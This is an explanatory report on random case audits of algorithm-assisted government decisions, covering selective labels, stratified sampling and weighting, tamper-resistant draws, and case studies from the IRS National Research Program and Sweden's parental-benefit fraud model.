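# Random auditing of algorithm-assisted case decisions in government

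## What a random case audit is and why agencies need one

A random case audit is a review of individual decisions that an agency picks by chance, with a known probability of selection for each case. Cases can be selected regardless of what a computer model or staff member concluded about them. Auditors use the results to estimate how often decisions are wrong, including decisions that nobody had reason to question.

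Public agencies use machine-learning models, which are programs that developers fit to records of past cases, to help staff decide which benefit claims to check, which tax returns to examine and which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. An algorithm-assisted decision is one that an official makes about a person's case with a model's output available, or from a caseload that a model selected. Staff look closely at the cases the model picks out and barely at the others, so the agency collects many findings about the people it already suspected and almost none about everyone else.

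### From application to appeal

Suppose a parent claims a benefit for days off work with a sick child. The model uses the dates, employer and income on the application to calculate a score, typically an estimate of the chance that the claim contains a mistake. A score above the agency's threshold amounts to a recommendation to check the claim. Claims above the threshold are flagged cases, and all others are unflagged cases. A caseworker opens the flagged claim, perhaps rings the employer, and then pays, reduces or refuses it. The parent receives a letter and can appeal.

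An override is a staff decision that departs from the recommendation. What counts as one depends on what the flag means. If the flag means "check this claim", a caseworker overrides it by paying without a check, but if it means "this claim is wrong", the caseworker overrides it by finding the claim in order. The override rate, the share of recommendations that staff depart from, is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because a low rate can come from a good model or from staff who approve whatever appears on the screen. The error detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that staff overturn, is more informative, but calculating it requires someone to establish which recommendations were wrong. In an audit, reviewers do this by comparing each recommendation with the reference decision, which is the answer they reach on the case.

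*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should treat the prediction, the official's decision and the eventual outcome as separate steps, because accuracy at one step does not carry over to the next. It cites a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given access to a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes and largely ignored it. It also points out that the person affected can do little except respond, appeal or contest.

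### A caseload of 20,000

A hypothetical agency makes 20,000 decisions a year, and its model flags 2,000 cases. Staff investigate all the flagged cases and confirm a problem in 600. The hit rate, the share of flagged cases in which staff confirm a problem, is 30%.

Nobody investigated the other 18,000. Some of them may be missed cases, that is, unflagged cases that should have been flagged, and the agency's records give no indication of how many. The consequences for the model's reputation are large:

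| Unflagged cases with a problem | Missed cases | All problems in the caseload | Share of problems the model caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 780 | 77% |
| 10% | 1,800 | 2,400 | 25% |
| 30% | 5,400 | 6,000 | 10% |

The hit rate is 30% in every row. In the last row, the model is useless because it flagged a tenth of the cases and caught a tenth of the problems, which is what an agency would expect from picking 2,000 cases at random. A random sample of the 18,000 unflagged cases would show roughly which row the agency is in. Even the split of flagged cases into 600 problems and 1,400 cleared cases rests on the judgment of staff, who can miss real problems or find problems that aren't there.

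### Selective labels

Computer scientists call the recorded true answer for a case its label. In the caseload above, only the cases that the model flagged have labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and illustrated it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so nobody can check predictions about the people who were detained. Medical researchers already knew the problem as verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors order the definitive test only for some patients, estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be biased. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same problem at child-maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome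 comes to light only when staff screen a report in. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes the general point that evaluation data come from the same decision system that the evaluators hope to improve.

If an agency counts every unchecked case as clean, a group it rarely checks will look honest because that group's problems rarely enter the records. Chang (2024) identifies the assumption that unchecked cases are clean as one of two hazards in disparate censorship, a form of selective labels. The other is that labelling can be biased to different degrees in different groups.

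More careful statistical corrections infer the missing answers from investigated cases that resemble the uninvestigated ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for such a correction. Among cases with the same recorded details, selection for investigation must be unrelated to the true answer, and every kind of case must have had some real chance of selection. The first condition fails when officials act on things that are not in the data, such as an applicant's manner at interview. The second fails in the running caseload, where cases scoring below the threshold had no chance of investigation. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for sample selection often cannot deal with selective labels, even when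 officials use no hidden information.

*The Selective Labels Problem* describes a partial solution called contraction, which uses differences between judges. An analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because their outcomes are known. The analyst then removes those the model rates riskiest, as if they had been detained, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares failures to appear among the remaining defendants with those among the defendants the stricter judge released. This works if cases are assigned to judges more or less at random and the judges differ in leniency. It doesn't work in an agency where all staff use the same threshold and investigate no cases below it.

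A random draw meets both conditions by design. It selects cases by chance, so selection is unrelated to the truth, and every case has a nonzero probability of being selected.

### Appeals, complaints and test scores

Appeals and complaints reveal only some of an agency's errors. In the running caseload, the 600 people against whom staff confirmed a problem can appeal, but only some will have the time, confidence and paperwork to do so. The 1,400 people whom staff investigated and cleared may have waited weeks for their money, but they have no adverse decision to appeal. People whom the agency overpaid without noticing have a strong incentive not to report it. Complaints also cover delay and rude treatment, but they too depend on someone deciding to write in. A rise in successful appeals is a good reason to look into a model, but a low number is only weak evidence that the model works and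 no evidence about missed cases.

Engstrom and Ho (2020) observe in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* that a court reviewing an algorithm-assisted decision would have the record of what the agency decided, but could not learn from it what officials would have decided without the tool.

Developers usually test a model by setting aside part of the historical data, running the finished model on it and reporting how often the model was right. If the historical data contain only investigated cases, the test does too. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues warn in *Bridging the gap* that developers can seriously overestimate a model's performance when the training and test data don't match the population it is later used on, and that biased selection is a common cause of this mismatch. Liu and colleagues give a hospital example, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. Outside researchers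 found that it had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it had raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when problems are rare. In the middle row of the table above, the model is right in 16,800 of the 20,000 cases, or 84%, but a program that flagged nobody would be right in about 88%. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) reports an example from a police modeller. A system for predicting road collisions appeared almost 100% accurate to senior managers because very few of its 40 million records were collisions, but only about one in five of its warnings was correct.

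Inspecting the model itself can show an auditor whether its developers neglected fairness or legal compliance, but not how many missed cases are among the 18,000. The UK's National Audit Office, which examines public spending, worked with audit bodies in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany on a catalogue of questions for auditors of machine-learning models. These auditors need to understand the coding languages and how developers built the models.

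### What practitioners describe

Veale and colleagues interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for the public sector in five OECD countries, in fields including tax, policing, justice and child protection. Their paper includes several accounts of the problem that a random case audit addresses, but no account of such an audit.

One police force had few reports of human trafficking until an intelligence tip led officers to look into car washes. The force's model then predicted trafficking at car washes and nowhere else. In the modeller's words, the force had "produced models that tell us where car washes are". Tax agencies run a similar risk because auditors use a model's output to guide fraud investigations, and developers train the next model on the auditors' findings. In the example caseload, developers would train next year's model on this year's 2,000 investigations, so a type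 of problem that the current model misses would stay out of the training data.

A modeller in a justice ministry said that staff sometimes used the model's output only when it agreed with their intuition, so an evaluation of the model alone would have missed this. The ministry also wanted to predict offending, but its records were of convictions, and the modeller worried that some racial groups might face a higher chance of conviction. Selecting people at random would not fix this problem if they were still scored by conviction.

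Most of the remedies in the interviews were informal. For example, intelligence officers annotated the crime maps with local knowledge and discussed them in weekly meetings. Veale and colleagues report that organisations regarded such practices as effective, though nobody had shown mathematically that they worked. Engstrom and Ho found a similar gap at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, which used software to flag suspicious disclosures by investment advisers. They knew of no serious attempt to compare the software's results with an investigator's independent judgement, particularly for disclosures it had not flagged.

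### What an agency can draw at random

An agency that wants to close the gap has a choice of what to randomise, and the choice determines what it can learn.

| What the agency draws | What staff do with the cases | Question the agency can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finished cases | Reviewers go through the file again and reach a reference decision | How often were decisions wrong? |
| Cases to investigate whatever their score | Investigators carry out a full check | How common are problems in the whole caseload, unflagged cases included? |
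| Cases to decide without the model | Officials decide with no score in front of them | Does the model make staff decisions better or worse? |

Re-reviewing finished cases is the cheapest of these and usually causes the claimant no trouble. US agencies already conduct similar quality audits. In Engstrom and Ho's description, staff review a random sample of cases to calculate performance figures. But the file for an unflagged claim may contain little beyond the application, and a reviewer cannot discover an undeclared job from an application that omits it.

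The US Internal Revenue Service runs two kinds of tax audit, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). Operational audits target returns that seem likely to reveal unpaid tax. The National Research Program selected about 15,000 returns a year at random to estimate non-compliance among all taxpayers, though the number had been falling and the programme was under pressure to shrink further. Critics object that random audits burden people who have complied and pass over areas of known non-compliance. That objection is fair, and is a reason to keep the sample no larger than the estimate requires.

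A Swedish case shows what random investigations can reveal. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analysed investigations from 2017 into temporary parental allowance, the benefit for parents of sick children. Out of 977,730 applications, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency had investigated 6,129 people. A model had selected 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were chosen at random. The random cases showed that women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women. The cases selected by the model could not alone have shown how often women and men in general made mistakes. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the agency later suspended the model after the country's data protection authority intervened.

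The same agency also read too much into a random sample. To estimate fraud, it had caseworkers check another random set of applications, and they found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. They did not establish whether the parents had made the mistakes on purpose. The agency nonetheless counted every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, which covered nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes. Lighthouse Reports calculated that the share would have been just over 6% with a cut-off of four days.

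A hold-out is a random set of cases that staff decide without the model, for comparison. Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies keep one whenever they adopt such a tool, and call the practice prospective benchmarking. Their example is Insight, software that the US Social Security Administration uses to check draft rulings on disability benefits for errors. The administration could switch Insight off for a random set of cases and compare those rulings with the ones judges made with its help. The main drawback is that cases in the hold-out don't get any benefit the tool brings.

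## Drawing the sample and weighting the results

Before reviewing any files, auditors decide which cases can be selected and how likely each one is to be selected. Statisticians call the list of eligible cases the sampling frame. A case missing from the frame has no chance of selection, and no later calculation can correct for its absence.

### Listing the cases

The sampling frame should list every decision the agency made between two fixed dates exactly once. Auditors must choose whether to count decisions or people. A parent who claims six times in a year appears six times on a list of claims but once on a list of claimants, and the two lists can give different error rates.

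The cases most likely to be missing from the auditors' list are those that no official worked on. If software pays unflagged claims automatically, those claims may never enter the system where caseworkers keep their files. Suppose this happened to 12,000 of the 18,000 unflagged claims in the running caseload. Auditors who took their list from the caseworkers' system would draw from the other 6,000 and learn nothing about the automatic payments. Closed files can also drop out when an agency archives them. A simple safeguard is to compare the number of cases on the list with an independent total, such as the payments and refusals in the agency's accounts.

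A sample of cases leaves out people who never applied, so it cannot show that the agency failed a parent who didn't apply because the form was confusing. Tax agencies face the same limit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) draws its random audits from filed returns, according to *Tax Gap*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS separately estimates the unpaid tax of people who should have filed but did not.

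### Setting the chances of selection

A simple random sample of 600 from the 20,000 decisions would contain about 60 flagged cases and 540 unflagged ones. Sixty is too few for auditors to learn much about the flagged cases, so they usually divide the list into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. The obvious division here is by the model's output. The auditors might draw 300 of the 2,000 flagged cases and 300 of the 18,000 unflagged ones, which gives each flagged case a 15% chance of selection and each unflagged case a chance of about 1.7%.

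Auditors should divide the list of cases by the output the agency recorded at the time of the decision, because a newer version of the model might score the same claim differently. They can also stratify by office, type of benefit or score band, or take extra cases from small groups of claimants they want to compare. The chances of selection can differ by any amount, provided that none is zero and the auditors record them all.

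### Making the draw hard to tamper with

An official who wanted a flattering result could run the draw several times and keep the best sample, or replace an awkward file with a tidier one. Auditors can make both kinds of interference visible by working in a fixed order:

1. They freeze the list, number the cases and compute a hash of the file. This is a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one entry. They lodge the hash with an outside body.
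2. They then obtain a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, from something nobody in the agency controls, such as a public dice roll or that evening's lottery numbers.
3. They run a published program on the frozen list with that seed. The same list, program and seed always produce the same sample, so an outsider with access to the list can repeat the draw.
4. They log each selected case with its stratum, its chance of selection and what became of it.

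The list of cases has to be final before anyone knows the seed, because someone who knew it in advance could add or remove entries until the draw avoided a particular file.

When reviewers cannot find a selected file, they should log it as missing rather than replace it with the next one on the shelf, since lost files may differ from the rest. They can then show how much the missing files could change the result. If reviewers found problems in six of the 300 unflagged cases but could not find another 15 files, the number with problems would be between six and 21. Scaled up to the 18,000, that is between 360 and 1,260 missed cases, before allowing for sampling error.

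### Weighting the results

Suppose that reviewers locate every file and find problems in 90 of the 300 flagged cases and six of the 300 unflagged ones, or 16% of the 600 cases. This raw rate is not an estimate for the agency's whole caseload, because it depends on how many flagged and unflagged cases the auditors chose to draw. If they had drawn 500 flagged and 100 unflagged cases and found problems at the same rate in each group, the raw rate would have been about 25%.

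The remedy is to count each case in proportion to the number of cases it stands for. That number, the sampling weight, is one divided by the case's chance of selection. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, a standard formula in survey statistics, adds up the weights of the cases in which reviewers found a problem:

estimated number of problems = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if audited case i has a problem and 0 if it does not, and pᵢ is that case's chance of selection. Dividing the total by the number of cases on the list gives the problem rate.

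| Stratum | Cases | Audited | Weight | Problems found | Estimated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 300 | 6.67 | 90 | 600 |
| Unflagged | 18,000 | 300 | 60 | 6 | 360 |
| Whole caseload | 20,000 | 600 | | 96 | 960 |

The weighted rate is 960 out of 20,000, or 4.8%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all the samples the auditors could have drawn equals the true total. A case with a 1-in-60 chance of selection appears in one sample out of 60 and counts as 60 cases there, so on average it counts once. The estimator is unbiased however good or bad the model is, because the formula uses only the model's strata.

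### How precise the estimate is

The estimate of 360 missed cases is based on six problem cases in the sample. If the sample had happened to include four, the estimate would have been 240, and if it had included nine, 540.

An exact interval is safer than the usual textbook interval, which works badly when the sample contains few problems. For six problems in 300 cases, the exact interval's lower limit is the problem rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain six or more problems, and its upper limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain six or fewer. These limits are about 0.7% and 4.3%, or roughly 130 to 780 missed cases. The textbook method takes the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, which here gives roughly 75 to 645 missed cases. If the sample contained no problems, the textbook range would have zero width.

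This is enough to rule out that 10% or 30% of the agency's unflagged cases had a problem, but not enough to say confidently what share of problems the model catches. The best estimate is that it catches 600 of 960, or about 62%. The share would be about 82% if the model missed 130 cases and about 43% if it missed 780. Uncertainty about the 600 widens this range a little.

If reviewers find no problems, auditors can use the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on the problem rate at about three divided by the number of cases reviewed. A sample of 300 with no problems is therefore still compatible with a rate of 1%, or 180 missed cases among the 18,000. At that rate, the chance that 300 random cases would all be clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An agency would need about 3,000 clean cases to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

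### When to sample a stratum more heavily

The unflagged stratum supplied only six of the 96 problems, but it accounts for about 90% of the sampling variance in the overall rate because each of its cases carries more weight. To estimate the overall rate most precisely, auditors should take more cases from large strata and from those where the answers vary more. The standard rule, which dates to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's work in 1934, makes each stratum's share of the sample proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. With the figures above, the sample would have about 160 flagged and 440 unflagged cases. The margin of error on the 4.8% overall rate would shrink only from about 1.5 percentage points to 1.3.

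A larger sample of unflagged cases makes the estimate of missed cases more precise. Since staff already investigate every flagged case, an agency could reasonably draw most of its audit sample from unflagged ones. If it reviewed 1,200 unflagged cases and again found problems in 2% of them, the range would narrow to roughly 230 to 530 missed cases.

The same imbalance appears in research on language-model labels. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, examined 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a model had labelled as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs but rarely flagged a job as remote when it wasn't, so checking only the flagged postings would have suggested that the labels were very accurate. Most of the uncertainty in the audit came from the largest unflagged stratum, where each posting read could represent 300. Farahat recommends reading unflagged records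 in every stratum, and reading the most where missed cases are likely.

That advice carries some risk if the auditors guess wrong about where missed cases are. Suppose they split the 18,000 unflagged claims into 3,000 just below the threshold and 15,000 far below it, and draw 200 from the nearer group and 100 from the other. Each sampled claim in the larger group then represents 150 claims, so a single unexpected problem there adds 150 to the estimate. Sampling heavily near the threshold improves the estimate if the model's scores still help predict problems below it, but auditors won't know whether they do before the first audit. An even spread is a sensible starting point, and the results can guide the next draw.

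### A random sample before launch

An agency can also draw a random sample before a model affects anyone. In *Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation of Benefits and Risks for AI* (2024), Vethman, Schaaphok and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, propose doing this before the usual pilot. They base the proposal partly on cases from TNO's AI Oversight Lab. They are concerned that public bodies tend to discover bias and legal problems during a pilot, when the model is already influencing decisions about people.

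In one fictional example, a model ranks welfare recipients for fraud inspections. The agency selects 100 recipients solely by random draw and inspects them in the ordinary way, with the ordinary consequences. Afterwards it asks other inspectors which of the 100 they would have chosen, and checks which ones the model would have given a high score. It can then count how many people with a problem each method would have found or missed, and how many compliant people each would have sent for inspection.

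The comparison with inspectors is the most useful part of the design. Vethman and colleagues observe that agencies often decide whether to launch a model without giving existing practice the same scrutiny. A model that misses a third of problems may still be an improvement if inspectors miss half. The random sample can also expose a fault in the training data. For example, if neighbours in one region report each other more often, past inspections will contain too many cases from that region.

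But a hundred inspections is a small sample. Vethman and colleagues calculate that when 10% of recipients break the rules, about 50 inspections are enough to estimate that rate to within eight percentage points. But those 50 would include only about five people who had broken the rules, too few to learn much about them. Even with 100 inspections and ten such people, the model might identify six and the inspectors four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of this size can reveal a badly wrong assumption about how common fraud is, but it can't show whether the model is slightly better or worse than the inspectors. The inspectors' answers are also hypothetical, and they are a fair test only if the inspectors see just the information they would have had before the visit.

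### The US National Research Program

The IRS uses the random audits of its National Research Program to estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. It also uses the results to estimate improper payments of tax credits and to update the models that select returns for ordinary audits. The random audits cover nearly every line of a return, while ordinary audits focus on particular issues.

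In the traditional design, the IRS sorted returns into groups and subgroups by characteristics such as reported income, self-employment and claims for refundable tax credits, and then drew at random within each. GAO lists the sample sizes, which fell sharply in 2016 as resources declined:

| Tax year | Approximate number of returns | Change in the design |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First sample |
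| 2006 | 12,800 | Switch to three-year estimates, which need fewer returns a year |
| 2007–2015 | 12,500–14,200 | No major change until 2015, when the IRS collected more data on a health-insurance credit |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Temporary cut to save money during a redesign |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 | New method for finding the minimum sample size |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half selected the traditional way, half with AI |
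| 2020 | 1,500 | AI-assisted random sample only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | AI-assisted random sample and a high-risk sample |

The AI-assisted pilot began with returns for 2019. Models score each return for the risk of non-compliance and the amount of tax at stake, and the IRS then draws two samples. For AI Sample 1, it groups returns by how much they might reveal about kinds of non-compliance that are new or have not been seen recently, and draws 1,500 at random from those groups. Every return has some chance of selection. For AI Sample 2, it re-sorts the remaining returns and selects 2,500 that are likely to lead to a large change in tax.

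AI Sample 1 is a stratified random sample like the one in the running caseload, so the IRS can weight it to represent all filers. AI Sample 2 is targeted. If the IRS takes returns from the top of a ranking, weighting cannot make them represent returns that had no chance of selection. In a year with 4,000 research audits, only 1,500 come from a draw in which every return had a chance of selection. All else being equal, a random sample of 1,500 has a margin of error about three times that of a sample of 14,000.

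Estimates for smaller categories lose more precision. The programme used to include over 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for low-income workers, but the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500 a year. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the overall tax gap estimate more uncertain, and that they were looking for ways to add data from ordinary audits. Adding that data would bring back the selective labels problem, so the IRS would need to correct statistically for how it chose those returns.

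GAO found that the IRS lacked the complete documentation an analyst would need to run or update the selection models. Draft papers set out design options without recording which ones the IRS had chosen. The IRS had not written down how it set the risk levels that the models use to sort returns, how to split the data before running the models, when to update the models, or how to validate an update. These gaps also affect the weights, because analysts who cannot reconstruct how a return came to be in a subgroup cannot check its chance of selection.

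The IRS said the paperwork was unfinished because the redesign was still a pilot. But it had stopped using the traditional method after tax year 2019 and had decided, before evaluating the new one, to continue with it. It also had no evaluation plan or performance targets.

The IRS had completed most of the documentation by August 2025, according to the list of recommendations for GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). This covered the chosen model options and risk levels, the technical specifications, and the process for updating the sample. The IRS had also written an evaluation plan, part of which was still in development, to compare the sampling methods on measures such as the share of audits that result in no change. A process for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities. GAO's recommendation to investigate why examiners miss some non-compliance also remained open.

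Staff losses may make the remaining work harder. The IRS research office told GAO it had lost 63 employees who had worked full-time or part-time on AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Combining random and targeted audits

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, by researchers from universities and the IRS, tests whether one algorithm could serve the purposes of both random and targeted audits. The researchers treat the choice of audits as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and learns from the results. Here each option is a tax return, and the payoff is the additional tax that an audit uncovers.

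The simplest approach is greedy: always audit the returns with the highest predicted payoff. This brings in a lot of money but leaves the agency relying on the model's predictions for every return it did not audit. The researchers' alternative, Adaptive Bin Sampling, gives risky returns a higher chance of selection without reducing anyone else's to zero. It works as follows:

1. A model predicts the payoff from each return. The algorithm can reserve some of the audits for the very highest predictions.
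2. A formula converts the predictions into scores. One setting controls how strongly the scores favour risky returns. At one extreme the draw is almost uniform, and at the other it is close to greedy.
3. The algorithm groups returns with similar scores into strata.
4. For each remaining audit, it picks a stratum with a probability proportional to the stratum's average score, and then picks a return at random within it.
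5. After the audits, analysts weight each result by the return's chance of selection, using the Horvitz-Thompson formula. They then retrain the model on the new results.

The audit in the running caseload is a crude version of the same idea. Staff investigate every flagged case, and auditors investigate each unflagged case with a chance of 1 in 60. Adaptive Bin Sampling replaces this single jump in the chance of selection with a gradual scale. It can also set a minimum chance, because a return with a very small chance of selection would have a very large weight and could distort the estimate.

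The researchers simulated the method on random audits from 2006 to 2014, all with known outcomes. Each year, the algorithm could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the results a year late. They repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsets of the data. In the table below, bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true value, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates. Both are percentages of the true value.

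| Method | Additional tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy, model-based estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with some random audits, model-based estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy with some random audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
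| Adaptive Bin Sampling, higher revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The lower-spread version of Adaptive Bin Sampling found 3.2 times as much tax as purely random audits, with almost no bias, but its estimates were less precise. The paper gives their variance as 1.7 times that of a random sample, but the figures behind this are standard deviations, so the variance was about 2.8 times as large. An agency using this method would need nearly three times as many audits to match the precision of the random sample.

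With bias and spread combined, the better version of Adaptive Bin Sampling was typically about 25% away from the truth, compared with about 15% for random audits and 10% for the model-based estimate in the table's third row. The researchers still reject model-based estimates for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that they are unbiased. This is a reasonable position for an official statistic. The researchers can measure the bias in a simulation, but an agency would need a random sample to do so.

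The approach also changed who faced an audit. Methods that found more tax tended to select people with higher incomes. These findings come from a small simulated population made up entirely of returns the IRS had already chosen at random, so the gains could be different in the full population of US taxpayers.

### Cost and burden

In the running example, fully investigating 300 unflagged claims would add 15% to the 2,000 investigations that staff already carry out. It would uncover about six problems and burden about 294 parents whose claims were in order.

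A research audit can be a heavy burden on the person selected. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) calls people selected for the IRS's research audits "guinea pigs". The Advocate, who heads an independent office within the IRS, describes fees for professional help, long hours gathering documents and the stress of an intensive audit. An audit that finds nothing can also make a taxpayer less compliant later, according to research cited in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*.

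Stopping random audits can also do harm. After a 1995 congressional hearing about the burden on taxpayers, the IRS came under pressure to end the programme's predecessor and stopped the audits. It could then no longer update the formulas it used to select returns for ordinary audits. The National Taxpayer Advocate concludes that the ageing formulas probably led to more audits of compliant people and less revenue. Ending random audits may therefore have moved the burden to other compliant taxpayers without reducing it. However, this effect does not justify any particular sample size, and the Advocate gives no figures for it.

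Vethman and colleagues respond that the charge of wasted effort assumes the existing selection method works better than chance, which agencies often do not know. They note that most fraud cases in Dutch welfare involve unintentional mistakes under complicated rules, so inspectors may find something on almost every visit and credit their own intuition. This argument is strong before an agency's first random sample and weaker afterwards. In the running caseload, the audit found problems in 30% of flagged cases and 2% of unflagged ones, so the agency would know that it was giving up efficiency for information.

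They also argue that a random inspection is less harmful than one prompted by an opaque model or an inspector's hunch. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. Someone who has seen the authorities make mistakes may not believe the selection was random, and may feel under suspicion anyway. Inspectors can be sceptical too, and may be less thorough if they know the case was picked at random, which would make the sample less reliable.

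Agencies can reduce the burden by reviewing existing files first and contacting claimants only when the file lacks the needed information. They can also give riskier cases a higher chance of selection. In the IRS simulation, Adaptive Bin Sampling reduced the share of audits that changed nothing from 53% to 38%, but made the estimate less precise.

Compensation is another possibility. The National Taxpayer Advocate wants Congress to pay people whose research audit doesn't change their tax, and to consider waiving any tax, interest and penalties the audits uncover, except in cases of fraud. A waiver might also improve the data, since people would have less reason to hide mistakes from the examiner. In 1995 the House Budget Committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for the expenses of such audits, but it was never adopted. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025) repeats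 the compensation proposal.

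## Reviewing the sampled cases

After the draw, reviewers examine each selected case and reach a reference decision. Auditors weight a reviewer's mistaken findings the same as correct ones when they estimate totals for the caseload. In the example caseload, one mistaken finding among the unflagged claims would have added 60 nonexistent missed cases to the estimate.

### The written standard

Before reviewing any cases, auditors should write down what makes a decision wrong. For the parental benefit, they have to choose whether a single wrongly paid day counts as an error or whether the overpayment must exceed some amount. They also need to decide which version of the rules applies and what reviewers should do when evidence is missing. These choices can greatly change the result, as the Swedish agency's cut-off for fraud did.

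A decision can be correct on the evidence and still have the wrong result. Suppose a parent sends a letter from her employer confirming a day off, but she worked that day. The caseworker who paid her followed the rules, yet she was not entitled to the money. Reviewers should record both whether the official decided correctly on the evidence in the file and whether the person was actually entitled. An agency needs the first answer to judge its staff and the second to estimate missed cases.

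Reviewers also have to look for errors that cost the claimant money. In its random audits, the IRS instructs examiners to be as alert to unclaimed deductions and credits as to unreported income. But examiners can choose how deeply to look, according to the IRS's *Distribution of Tax Year 2014-2015 Individual Income Tax and Self-Employment Tax Underreporting* (2024). If they overlook unclaimed credits, the IRS will overstate how much tax people on low and middle incomes underpay.

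### Independent and blind reviewers

Reviewers should come from outside the team that handled the case. Officials have a reason to defend their own decisions, and their close colleagues may be reluctant to criticize them.

In a blind review, the reviewer doesn't know the model's output or why the auditors chose the case. A reviewer who knows that the model flagged a claim may search it harder and find more problems, which would make the model look better than it is. Auditors can put flagged and unflagged cases in a single unmarked queue, much as the UK's welfare department mixes random referrals with those from its model for benefit advances.

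Hiding the score from reviewers may not hide whether the model flagged a claim. In the running caseload, staff investigated only the flagged claims, so a reviewer who sees a note of a call to the employer can tell that the claim was flagged. Auditors can withhold the investigator's notes and the original decision until the reviewer has given a provisional answer.

A second reviewer should read a share of the cases without seeing the first reviewer's answers. Auditors should draw some of these at random from the cases the first reviewer cleared, because a second reviewer who saw only the cases with reported problems could remove false findings but not catch problems the first reviewer missed.

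The auditors also need a rule for disagreements, such as sending the case to a third, more senior reader. They should keep the two original answers, because these show how reliable the reviewers are. If nobody can settle a case, the auditors can mark it as undetermined and calculate the results with such cases counted each way, as they would for missing files.

### Re-reading the file or gathering new evidence

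A reviewer who only re-reads the file can find an arithmetic error, a misapplied rule or a document the caseworker overlooked. To find an undeclared job, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the file, such as from payroll records, the employer or the claimant.

The IRS varies how thoroughly it reviews randomly selected returns. Staff first compare each return with forms from employers, banks and other third parties. If everything on a simple return matches and nothing seems to be missing, they do not contact the taxpayer. If a return raises only a few simple questions, they handle them by post or telephone. They send complicated returns to an examiner, who meets the taxpayer and may visit the business.

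Checking against outside records works well for some kinds of income and badly for others. GAO reports that taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when third parties report it in detail, but about 55% when there is little or no such reporting. GAO also looked at an estimated 1.9 million taxpayers who had reported losses or no income. By the examiners' figures, about 37% of them belonged in a higher income category, sometimes a much higher one.

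An agency that contacts claimants only when a file looks incomplete will miss undeclared jobs that a complete file doesn't show. It can limit the cost of finding them by re-reading every sampled file and gathering new evidence on only a random share of those that look sound. Auditors would then weight the results from that share to represent all the files that looked sound.

### How often trained officials disagree

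In 2014, Public Health – Seattle & King County began a trial of peer review among its food safety inspectors. It randomly assigned half of them to spend one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. Each pair scored the same kitchen separately and then discussed their differences. Ho (2017) reports in *Does Peer Review Work?* that the pairs disagreed 60% of the time.

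That figure is for whole inspections, in which inspectors apply many rules at once, so it does not mean that they disagreed on 60% of individual rules. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, report that inspectors cited major violations differently even when they agreed on the food risks, so the disagreements were not only about what they had seen. In response, the county wrote standards for common violations that were scored inconsistently, and trained staff to apply them.

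Ho also compared more than 28,000 inspections that the two groups carried out on their own. Peer review raised the number of violations inspectors detected by 17% to 19% and appeared to make inspectors more consistent, though substantial differences between them remained. Ho attributes the increase to inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations. The trial is good evidence that discussing real cases makes officials' decisions more consistent, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate, because there was no separate record of which violations were actually present.

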